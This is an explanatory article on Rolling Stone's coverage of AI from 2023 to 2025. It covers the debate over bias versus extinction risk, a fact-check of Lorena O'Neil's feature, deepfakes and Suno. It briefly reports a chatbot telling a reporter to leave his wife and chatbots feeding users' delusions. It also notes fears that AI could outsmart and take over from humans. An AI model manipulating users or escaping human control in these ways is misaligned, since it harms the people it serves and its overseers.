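# Rolling Stone's coverage of artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

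## What is Rolling Stone, and what argument about AI did it enter in 2023?

Rolling Stone is an American monthly magazine of music, politics and popular culture. Between 2023 and 2025, it covered artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through people the technology had hurt or might replace, including women who appear in faked images, working musicians and the families of heavy ChatGPT users. In spring 2023, some of the best-known people in the field warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and other researchers replied that the harm it was already doing deserved attention first. Lorena O'Neil's August feature, which also ran in Rolling Stone India as *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), sided with the researchers concerned about present harm.

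### The magazine and its owner

Jann Wenner and the music critic Ralph J. Gleason founded Rolling Stone in San Francisco in 1967 with $7,500 that Wenner borrowed from his family and his future wife's parents. Wenner told readers of the first issue that it would cover both the music and the attitudes around it, and the magazine soon covered politics too. Hunter S. Thompson wrote about politics for it in the 1970s, when it also ran a 30,000-word feature on Charles Manson. In 2010 Michael Hastings's article "The Runaway General" led General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of international forces in Afghanistan, to resign. The AI features are in the same tradition. They are long, they follow named people, and they usually make the writer's sympathies plain (O'Neil's last sentence is "This time, let's listen").

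In June 2023 the magazine had a print circulation of about 423,000. Its online reach was far larger. The editor, Noah Shachtman, counted more than two billion views in the year to February 2024, though one person can account for hundreds of views. Penske Media Corporation, a family-owned publisher that also owns Variety, Billboard and The Hollywood Reporter, bought a controlling stake in the magazine in 2017 and the rest in 2019. The founder's son, Gus Wenner, stayed on as chief executive. In May 2025 he became executive chairman and Julian Holguin, a former president of Billboard, replaced him as chief executive, according to headlines on TheWrap's *Rolling Stone* page.

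Shachtman joined in 2021 from The Daily Beast, a news site, bringing several of its staff with him, and widened the political coverage. O'Neil's feature was published while he was editor. On 9 February 2024 he announced that he would leave on 1 March. Darcy's CNN report, *Rolling Stone’s editor-in-chief exits magazine after brief run*, describes a disagreement between Shachtman and Gus Wenner and does not mention Penske. TheWrap (2024) cited an unnamed source who had told The New York Times that the differences were editorial. Neither report connects the departure with AI. Sean Woods, the deputy editor, and Lisa Tozzi, the digital director, ran the magazine in the interim, and in August 2025 Woods and Shirley Halperin became joint editors-in-chief. Critical coverage of AI continued after Shachtman left, including Miles Klee's 2025 reports on ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality.

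Rolling Stone's owner, Penske Media, has money at stake in how AI develops. In September 2025 it sued Google in federal court in Washington over AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. It was the first such suit by a major US publisher, according to Claims Journal's *Rolling Stone, Billboard Owner Penske Sues Google Over AI Overviews* (2025). Penske argued that publishers who want to appear in Google's results have to let Google use their articles in the summaries too, and that Google can impose this condition because it holds nearly 90 percent of the US search market. Without such dominance, Penske said, Google would have to pay publishers. Penske alleged that Overviews already appeared on about a fifth of the searches that link to its sites, and said its affiliate revenue (commissions on purchases that begin on its pages) had dropped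 by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. Google called the claims meritless and said the summaries lead people to search more and send traffic to a wider variety of sites.

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske's antitrust case against Google on 30 September 2026. He wrote that Penske had pleaded only an "expectation" that Google would send it readers in return for free content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement", as reported by Bryant (2026) in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. Mehta acknowledged the financial pressure on publishers but said that antitrust law could not stand in for legislation, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), which relays The Verge's reporting. The ruling leaves open who should pay for the journalism behind AI answers.

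There is no evidence that the lawsuit shaped any article. O'Neil wrote critically about Google two years before Penske sued, and Klee wrote about ChatGPT, which belongs to OpenAI. Still, from September 2025 the magazine's parent was suing one of the largest AI developers, which is a reason to read the magazine's later AI coverage with that interest in mind.

### From robots to chatbots

Rolling Stone had already covered AI at length in March 2016, in a two-part special report by Jeff Goodell. The first part was out by March 1, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted a notice of it (IEET, 2016). Goodell visited the Berkeley laboratory of Pieter Abbeel, who uses methods from child psychology to teach robots and calls the lab a "robot nursery school". In a passage reproduced in the Computing Research Association's summary, *Rolling Stone Special Report on Artificial Intelligence*,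 Goodell grants that AI may help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but predicts that its nearer effects will include more surveillance, less privacy and busier telemarketers. He also asks whether machines will someday think for themselves.

The second part, on self-driving cars and the future of warfare, came out on 9 March. *Inside the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Goodell, 2016) opens in the back seat of a Google Lexus with nobody at the wheel. The car comes to a full stop at stop signs ("something no Californian ever does") and brakes for no clear reason beside a row of parked cars. So the magazine had already covered AI with curiosity and some worry. But a reporter had to go and visit these robots and cars, while seven years later most readers could try the new technology at home by typing into a box.

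Behind that box was a large language model (LLM): a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training works roughly as follows. The model receives a piece of text that breaks off, say "The band walked out on", and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program checks those probabilities against the word that really came next, perhaps "stage", and adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are billions in a large model, so that "stage" would score slightly higher another time. Then it does the same with the next piece, and keeps going through a large part of the public internet. To write, the finished model chooses a likely word, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. (Strictly, the units are often fragments of words, and companies train chatbots further so that they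 answer a question instead of merely continuing it.)

This method has two consequences that mattered in 2023. The model learns whatever patterns its text contains, including prejudices, which is the root of the complaint about AI bias in O'Neil's feature. The method also doesn't check whether a sentence is true.

People drew a third conclusion that is much shakier. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described LLMs as predicting text from patterns without actual understanding, and judged them not very good at innovating. Prediction is a fair description of how they are trained. But the judgment about innovation was about the models of May 2023, and it does not follow from the training method. To predict the next line of a proof or a computer program well, a model may have to learn a good deal of what the proof or program is about, and testing is needed to find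 out how much it learns.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google was already using LLMs in its search engine, as O'Neil noted, but ChatGPT let anyone with a browser type a question for free and get an answer in ordinary sentences. It had more than a million users within a few weeks, according to a news clip in an episode of the podcast longviewinvestigations. By the following summer O'Neil could list chatbots that wrote students' term papers and home cooks' recipes, publishers who used them in place of journalists, and one chatbot that had told a reporter to leave his wife. A general-interest magazine had good reason to cover these stories, since they were about school, work and marriage and readers could follow them without knowing anything about computing.

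### The argument of spring 2023

O'Neil joined a dispute over whether AI's present harms or its extinction risk deserved priority, and whether talk of extinction was helping or getting in the way. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do to people, such as wrongful arrest, biased hiring, faked images or worsened delusions. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI far more capable than people could kill or permanently displace humanity. Hardly anyone in the dispute opposed preventing either.

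An early clash came in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of LLMs, known as "Stochastic Parrots" for its image of a system that strings likely words together without regard to meaning. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, were unhappy with the citation. On 31 March (the date given in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*), they published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

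The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds had overshadowed these measures.

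A month later the warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, who was much harder to accuse of hype. He had spent decades on neural networks, the family of methods behind LLMs, and had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for that work. His exit from Google was news around the world by 2 May, when DW published *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He was 75 and left partly because of his age. He had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He argued that month that many copies of the same model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which human brains cannot do. He asked how people would survive if machines surpassed them this way, a question Hamilton (2023) used in the headline of *The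 ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. O'Neil's feature uses the name "AI Doomers" for powerful men in the industry who had begun to warn about their own technology. The label suits the chief executives better than the whole list, which also included professors of climate science and nuclear technology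 and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

Bender answered the same day on Twitter, in a post that Goudarzi quoted. She wrote that the "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from their own data theft, heavy energy use, spreading of bias and pollution of public information. This accusation about motive may fit some executives, who kept building the systems they warned about. It fits Hinton badly, since he had just left his employer, and the danger could be real even if every signer had something to sell.

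The best reason for the warning is that extinction is irreversible, so the precautions have to come before the proof. After a wrongful arrest, a city can still compensate the man and stop using the software. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the risk to pandemics, which he thought the public ignored until COVID-19, when it was late to start building institutions.

The best argument for focusing on present harms is that they have identifiable victims and people who can be held to account. A regulator can already examine a biased hiring tool and make its owner change it, but in 2023 nobody could identify the system that would threaten humanity or a rule that would reliably stop it. The people harmed today often have little power to refuse the technology, and they lose the most if officials spend their time on future risks.

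The dispute depends partly on whether attention to one danger actually takes attention from the other. Neither camp offered much evidence on this in spring 2023, and many people held both concerns. The center itself said in a press release that it was crucial to address the negative effects people already feel. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that wanted urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future hazards. Hinton also held both concerns, but he ranked them. He told Rolling Stone that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently" but that the replacement of humans by a smarter digital intelligence was the more serious threat. O'Neil printed his answer but sided with the women who disagreed.

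### The main articles by date

- **March 2016:** Goodell, *Inside the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, in two parts, on robots, self-driving cars and warfare.
- **August 2023:** Lorena O'Neil, *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, on researchers who had warned of biased systems.
- **March 2024:** Brian Hiatt, *A ChatGPT for Music Is Here*, on the song generator Suno.
- **April 2024:** Lorena O'Neil's interview with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez about deepfakes, AI-made media that imitate a real person.
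- **May 2025:** Miles Klee, *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, on ChatGPT users and their families.
- **June 2025:** Miles Klee, *He Had a Mental Breakdown Talking to ChatGPT. Then Police Killed Him*, on a single death.
- **November 2025:** Miles Klee's report on Spiralism, a loose online community that shares mystical beliefs produced with chatbots.

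## What did "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI" argue, and does it hold up?

O'Neil argued in August 2023 that AI was already hurting people, that women in the field had documented the damage years earlier, and that governments began to listen only when the harm threatened everyone else. She built her case on five researchers: Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan. Most of them work on algorithmic bias, which means systematically worse results for some groups, often because of a system's training data. The original papers mostly support O'Neil's claims about bias, though she gets several details wrong. Her case against people who fear AI could cause human extinction is weaker.

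### What GPT-2 read

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI group. She told O'Neil that she would see four or five Black attendees at AI conferences of five to seven thousand people. She and six colleagues wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of LLMs. *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2022) names all seven, but the published version lists only four, one of them the thinly disguised "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

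*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a huge collection of web text can still be narrow, because people are left out at several stages. Some aren't online, some don't feel welcome on a site, and some write pages that crawlers miss or filters remove. Surveys cited in the paper found that men made up 67 percent of US Reddit users, and women and girls no more than 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering can narrow the text further. One large dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. The list included "twink", so the filter would have removed pages that gay men wrote for each other along with the pornography.

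An LLM trained on such text can pick up its prejudice without anyone programming it in, because the model learns how often words follow one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the woman worked as a" is followed by "nurse" 20% of the time and by "judge" 1% of the time. The model does best in training by giving the two words roughly those probabilities, so when it writes, it completes the phrase with "nurse" about twenty times as often as with "judge".

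O'Neil illustrates this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It continued "the man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and "the woman worked as" with a line about a prostitute. It described the white man as a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president, and the Black man as "a pimp for 15 years". Those four lines prove little by themselves, because GPT-2's output is partly random and would differ the next time.

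The study they come from has better evidence. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, wrote ten sentence openings, five about jobs and five about reputation ("was known for"), and filled in six groups: women, men, Black people, white people, gay people and straight people. They generated 500 samples for each group and type of opening, then used a classifier to judge whether each sample made the group look good or bad. Ordinary sentiment software was unsuitable because it rated "worked as a pimp" neutral. In both types, Black people looked worse than white people, and gay people looked worse than straight people. Women looked worse than men in sentences about jobs, but men looked worse in sentences about reputation, a result O'Neil leaves out. The classifier matched human judgment a little under 80 percent of the time, so the direction of these results is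 more reliable than their exact size.

She also misdescribes GPT-2's training data, listing Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit among its sources. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, with every Wikipedia page removed. Reddit's mostly young, male users did in effect choose the training data, but the shortage of women among Wikipedia's contributors can't explain GPT-2's output.

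A bigger omission from the feature is environmental harm, which Bender and Gebru's paper discusses first. They cite an estimate that one training procedure for a language model emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tons a year for the average person, and ask whether people in the Maldives should bear the environmental effects of English-language software.

### How Gebru left Google

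By Gebru's account, the paper had passed Google's usual approval process before the company wanted its employees' names off it. After calls and emails on Thanksgiving Day 2020, she wrote to her manager's manager, offering to take her name off if Google revealed who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would consider resigning. She then emailed women colleagues at Google Brain, the company's best-known AI team, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling them to stop writing their documents. The next day she learned that she no longer worked at Google.

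Google maintained that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the paper raised valid concerns but "ignored too much relevant research". In 2021 he apologized for how the company had handled her exit, and Google changed some of its procedures. It never released the results of its internal investigation.

On the facts O'Neil reports, "fired" is the better word, because Gebru offered only to consider resigning. Google's reason is less clear. Gebru herself tweeted that night that she was fired over the email to her colleagues, so saying Google fired her for the paper is too simple, even if the dispute began with it.

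### Faces and arrests

Buolamwini came to the subject as a student, when face-detection software kept missing her dark-skinned face and she had to test her projects on a fair-skinned roommate. A few years later, another project failed to detect her face until she put on a white Halloween mask.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, measured the problem with official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist graded their skin type. In spring 2017 the two ran the portraits through three commercial products that label a face as male or female, and counted the errors:

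| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An error rate above a third on posed official portraits is very bad, since a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. O'Neil's two figures, 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for "white men", are both real, but they come from different companies' products. The gap within IBM's product was slightly wider. The study also sorted people by skin type, not race. The pattern held among the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality, so bad photographs don't explain the result.

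O'Neil attributes the errors to a shortage of Black and brown faces in the training data. That is plausible, but the companies had not disclosed what they trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru did show that lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 percent of two public collections of test faces.

O'Neil then moves to wrongful arrests, where the evidence has a gap. Labeling a face as female is a different task from identifying the person in a police database, which Buolamwini and Gebru left to future work. Other tests have partly filled this gap. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the US standards agency NIST found that most face-recognition algorithms misidentify people of color, women and the elderly more often, though the most accurate ones show very small differences.

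Wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition have continued. O'Neil described two by Detroit police. They arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020, and later Porcha Woodruff, whom they held for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant. O'Neil places Woodruff's arrest in summer 2023, but a list from the ACLU of Georgia gives February. That list now has more than a dozen names, at least three of them from 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, most of them involving Black people. In Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the plaintiff, Robert Dillon, is the fifteenth. Dillon is white, and he had told police that he was more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime, according to CBS News' *Florida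 man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody can compare them with the number of searches police run.

Some of the recent cases are worse than those O'Neil could cite. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

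In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a bad check presented at a bank he had not visited. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the department's own policy already treated a face recognition match as only a lead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective denies wrongdoing and the case has not gone to trial, but the allegation is close to what Buolamwini told O'Neil, that lives are at stake because of "an overreliance on technical systems". More accurate software would help, but police could still jail a look-alike if they don't check the suspect's alibi.

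O'Neil incorrectly wrote that the European Union had "already" banned public facial recognition of the kind used in airports. The European Parliament had only voted, in June 2023, to include a ban in its negotiating position on the AI Act. The act became law in 2024, and its ban took effect in February 2025. The ban covers live identification by police in public places, with exceptions, and does not stop an airport from checking a traveler's face against a passport.

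### Search results, Twitter feeds and a housing score

Safiya Noble was looking for activities for her daughter and nieces when she typed "Black girls" into Google and got pages of racist pornography. That search led to her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*. Other people had written those pages, so the harm lay in Google ranking them first for a search a child might make.

Noble also suspects that Google scanned library books partly to gather training data, perhaps including data for its chatbot Bard. Google told O'Neil that its models train on "data from the open web", which can include publicly available data. The company's report on the model behind Bard lists books as training data, but that doesn't show they came from the library scans. O'Neil fairly presents the claim as Noble's theory.

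Rumman Chowdhury joined Twitter in spring 2021 to lead a team that tested the company's algorithms for bias. O'Neil reports that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favored the faces of white women over those of people of color. O'Neil also credits Chowdhury's team with a randomized experiment on nearly two million accounts, which found that Twitter's ranking amplified the political right more than the left. In Canada, ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent, where 100 percent means double the reach a party would have in a chronological feed. But the experiment ran from April to August 2020, months before Chowdhury arrived, so her team may have analyzed or published it but can't have run it under her.

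The result also differs from the others in that it shows the ranking had a political effect, but not whether the algorithm's design or users' reactions to right-wing posts caused it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company eliminated the team. Chowdhury later founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run an event in August 2023 where thousands of people tried to make commercial chatbots misbehave.

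Seeta Peña Gangadharan, of the London School of Economics, worries about a problem that better data would not fix. In 2018 a colleague interviewed an older Black woman, identified by the pseudonym Mellow, who was looking for housing in Los Angeles. Caseworkers entered her details into the city's system for matching homeless people with homes and told her that her "vulnerability index" score made her ineligible. Several appeals failed, and she got a review only after she cornered a city official at a public event.

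This is one person's story, and O'Neil does not establish that the score involved AI. It still illustrates Gangadharan's point well, because Mellow would have had no way to argue with even a perfectly accurate score. Gangadharan expects agencies to adopt LLMs for the same reason they adopted scores, to save money.

### "Spicy autocorrect"

Chowdhury and her colleagues call LLMs "spicy autocorrect", and O'Neil picks up the phrase, writing that an LLM is, on close inspection, a sophisticated application of predictive text. Bender and Gebru had gone further in their paper, writing that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when such models pass tests of it.

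The comparison to predictive text on a phone was a fair description of the training task, but it has proved a poor guide to what the models could come to do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. A computer has checked the proof. In November 2026 a system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

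Chowdhury also dismisses the idea that AI systems are hard to understand, and says the mystery disappears once outsiders can examine the code. But the code mostly describes how to train and run a model. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and publishing those numbers does not explain them. Outside testing for bias, which she has done more than most to promote, is still worthwhile. The bias findings don't depend on the phrase either, since a system that can prove theorems can still repeat the prejudices in its training text.

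### The case against the "AI Doomers"

O'Neil makes four criticisms of the "AI Doomers". They fear something hypothetical while real people are suffering. Chowdhury says they can focus on hypothetical dangers because they are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality. They stand to make a fortune from the technology. They also present themselves as the only people able to control it, which Chowdhury calls "insane".

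The charge about money has the best evidence. O'Neil cites Time's reporting that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI law. That justifies some suspicion of the company's chief executive, who also signed a warning about extinction from AI. O'Neil also cites The New York Times's judgment that the safety promises companies made to President Biden in July 2023 were more symbolic than substantive.

The point about privilege is weaker. It may explain why some people worry about one danger and not another, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. The extinction statement also did not claim that only AI companies could help. It compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments mostly handle.

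The label also doesn't fit everyone O'Neil applies it to. She describes the signers as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, but they also included climate scientists and a former president of Estonia, who had no obvious way to make a fortune from the technology.

Hinton, who had left Google by then, told Rolling Stone that he had never interacted with Gebru there and had kept quiet about her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He had said on CNN that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines that outsmart people and take over. He stood by that when the magazine asked, but also called for urgent action on bias. O'Neil's summary, that Hinton is more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality", gets his ranking right but leaves out his call for action on bias. She also answers that racism and sexism are themselves "an existential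 concern", using "existential" to mean danger to particular people's lives, whereas Hinton meant the survival of the species.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Much of the feature's force comes from the suspicion that louder warnings about a future AI doomsday drowned out earlier ones about present harms. Many others shared this suspicion. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes it, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

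In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the suspicion on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments, some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

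Reading the catastrophe items made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The one hint of distraction was in the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

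*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, also suggests that present harms matter to the public. Concern about AI rose after messages about jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilization.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that ordinary readers stop caring about biased software once they hear that AI might end the world. But O'Neil was at least as worried about presidents and regulators, and a survey of people who have just read five headlines can't show how a government divides its time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation about Hoes and Gilardi's result, and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

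Proving distraction at that level requires establishing several links. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harm. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The feature itself is a small counterexample, because O'Neil used Hinton's front-page warning and the extinction statement as an occasion to introduce Rolling Stone's readers to Gebru, Buolamwini and the others.

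## What else did the magazine report, from deepfakes to AI-made music?

Rolling Stone covered deepfakes with alarm and AI-made music with a good deal of wonder. Suno, a start-up whose software generates whole songs, let the magazine's reporters into its offices and spoke openly with them. One of its investors was also candid, and the record labels quoted his remarks when they sued the company.

### Murdered children on TikTok

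EJ Dickson reported on TikTok accounts that posted deepfakes of murder victims, mostly children, telling viewers how they had died. The story came out about a day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Kotaku Australia wrote that it ran "on Wednesday", which would be 31 May 2023, and Tech Nuggets with Technology's *A look at the grotesque world of AI true-crime-victim TikTok* (2023) lists it under Dickson's name on 1 June.

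In one clip, a girl called "Rody Marie Floyd" says her grandmother locked her in an oven when she was 21 months old. The real child, Royalty Marie Floyd, was 20 months old when her grandmother stabbed and burned her in 2018, according to All That's Interesting. Other videos changed the victim's race. In a Twitter thread reposted as *TikTok creators use AI to post videos of real-life child murder victims*, Dickson pointed out that Junko Furuta, a murdered Japanese teenager, often appeared as a white girl.

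Some of these errors may have been deliberate. TikTok prohibited deepfakes of private individuals, and a clip with the wrong face and name is harder to recognize as a fake of a particular person. Some accounts said instead that they avoided real photographs out of respect for the families. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed to Dickson that the videos broke the rule. The company took down @truestorynow, which had nearly 50,000 followers. Al-Sibai reported in *True Crime Ghouls Are Using AI to Resurrect Murdered Children* that the other account Dickson named was gone too. But a quick search by Kotaku's writer turned up a clip with more than two million views.

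Paul Bleakley, who teaches criminal justice at the University of New Haven, told Dickson that the videos could "revictimize people who have been victimized before". He asked readers to imagine a parent finding a version of their dead child online, describing the killing in a strange, high-pitched voice. Changing the face does little to help, because the parent will recognize the crime. Bleakley was describing a risk and had not studied how families reacted, but his point is hard to dispute.

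The issue is consent more than the technology. Document Journal (2023) contrasted the TikTok clips with a deepfake music video in which the murdered British rapper Depzman describes the night he was stabbed. His mother, Alison Cope, led that project as part of a campaign against knife crime. Parents who had not consented had little legal recourse, because no federal law banned such videos and defamation claims are hard to bring on behalf of the dead.

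Lorena O'Neil came back to deepfakes in April 2024, when she interviewed Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had been a target of pornographic deepfakes. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, but the law does not cover a deepfake of a murdered child recounting the murder.

The videos Dickson found were early examples of a practice that has continued. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a study of real-world cases, documents TikTok creators giving voices to dead or missing children in August 2023, some months after her story. It also documents a use that is harder to condemn, in which two activist groups recreated the voices of school-shooting victims in February 2024 to press Congress on gun violence.

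Enforcement is still inconsistent. In 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found more than 20 videos impersonating a woman whom an immigration officer killed in Minneapolis that January, and dozens of deepfakes of other people who had died tragically. TikTok deleted 41 of the 102 videos that Indicator flagged.

The magazine also reported on living victims. In March 2026 Ella Chakarian wrote about podcasters and TikTok creators who had found copies of themselves advertising companies they had never heard of. MIT FutureTech's *The MIT AI Risk Initiative featured in Rolling Stone* (2026) quotes a passage in which she cites a database where reports of AI disinformation and scams rose from 20 in 2022 to 211 in 2025. The database collects media reports, so some of the rise may come from journalists paying more attention.

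### A blues song in fifteen seconds

For *A ChatGPT for Music Is Here*, dated 17 March 2024, Brian Hiatt visited Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and typed "solo acoustic Mississippi Delta blues about a sad AI". About 15 seconds later he had a finished song in which a voice sang "I'm just a soul trapped in this circuitry".

OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote the song's lyrics, as MusicRadar's *I'm just a soul trapped in this circuitry* explains, and Suno's own model, trained on audio, produced the recording. Hiatt's prompt contained no melody, chords or tempo, so the audio model had to supply them, along with the vocals and guitar.

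The second job is much harder. A lyric is a few hundred words at most, while a CD-quality recording stores 44,100 numbers a second for each channel, or more than five million for two minutes of music. Music generators usually handle this by compressing the sound into a shorter code and predicting that piece by piece, much as an LLM predicts words. Even then, the voice has to stay in tune with the guitar and sound like the same person through the last verse.

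Hiatt had covered AI music for a year, and leading experts had told him it would be a long time before anyone could get a whole song from a typed description. Earlier systems, including Google's, were best at electronic instrumentals. He chose Delta blues because it was the most human music he could think of and he expected Suno to fail. In Ta and Chiriguayo's *Suno AI can produce pro songs. What’s it mean for musicians?*, for the California radio station KCRW, he calls himself "amazed, disturbed, unsettled, freaked out" by the result and says it was "way ahead of schedule".

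Suno would not tell him what recordings it had trained on. Antonio Rodriguez, one of its investors, told the magazine that Suno had no licenses for the music and that a lawsuit was "the risk we had to underwrite", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). He said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had had deals with the labels when it started, because it needed to build the product "without the constraints".

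Hiatt told KCRW that a major manager of producers and songwriters had said to him that Suno could upend the market for songs in commercials and television shows. Many independent artists depend on those fees, and an advertiser who needs 30 seconds of guitar music may not care who plays it. Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder, told the magazine that the company wanted to get a billion people more engaged with music and was "not trying to replace artists". Shulman and the manager could both be right, since people may enjoy making songs for their friends while musicians lose advertising work.

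### Version 4 and an artist named TaTa

The magazine returned to Suno on 19 November 2024, the day the company released version 4 of its model. By then the labels had sued Suno. Rolling Stone India's *AI Music Is More Realistic Than Ever*, a reprint of the US report, describes new offices near Harvard, a staff that had grown from about 12 to more than 50 since February, and a studio with real guitars. The reporter wrote some lyrics, asked for "organic country" and could "practically see the worn hat on the nonexistent vocalist" when listening to the result.

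The report explains well how the model improved. Chatbot makers can test their models on law-school admission tests, but no such test exists for songs, so Suno collected its users' preferences. Its website returns two versions for every prompt, and each time someone prefers one, the company learns a little more about what people like.

Shulman also said that someone will train a model on no Neil Young and then get "a spitting image of Neil Young" out of it by describing his voice well enough. This argument was convenient for a company accused of copying, but it may still be right. If it is, the labels could win in court and still be unable to protect a singer's sound by controlling training data.

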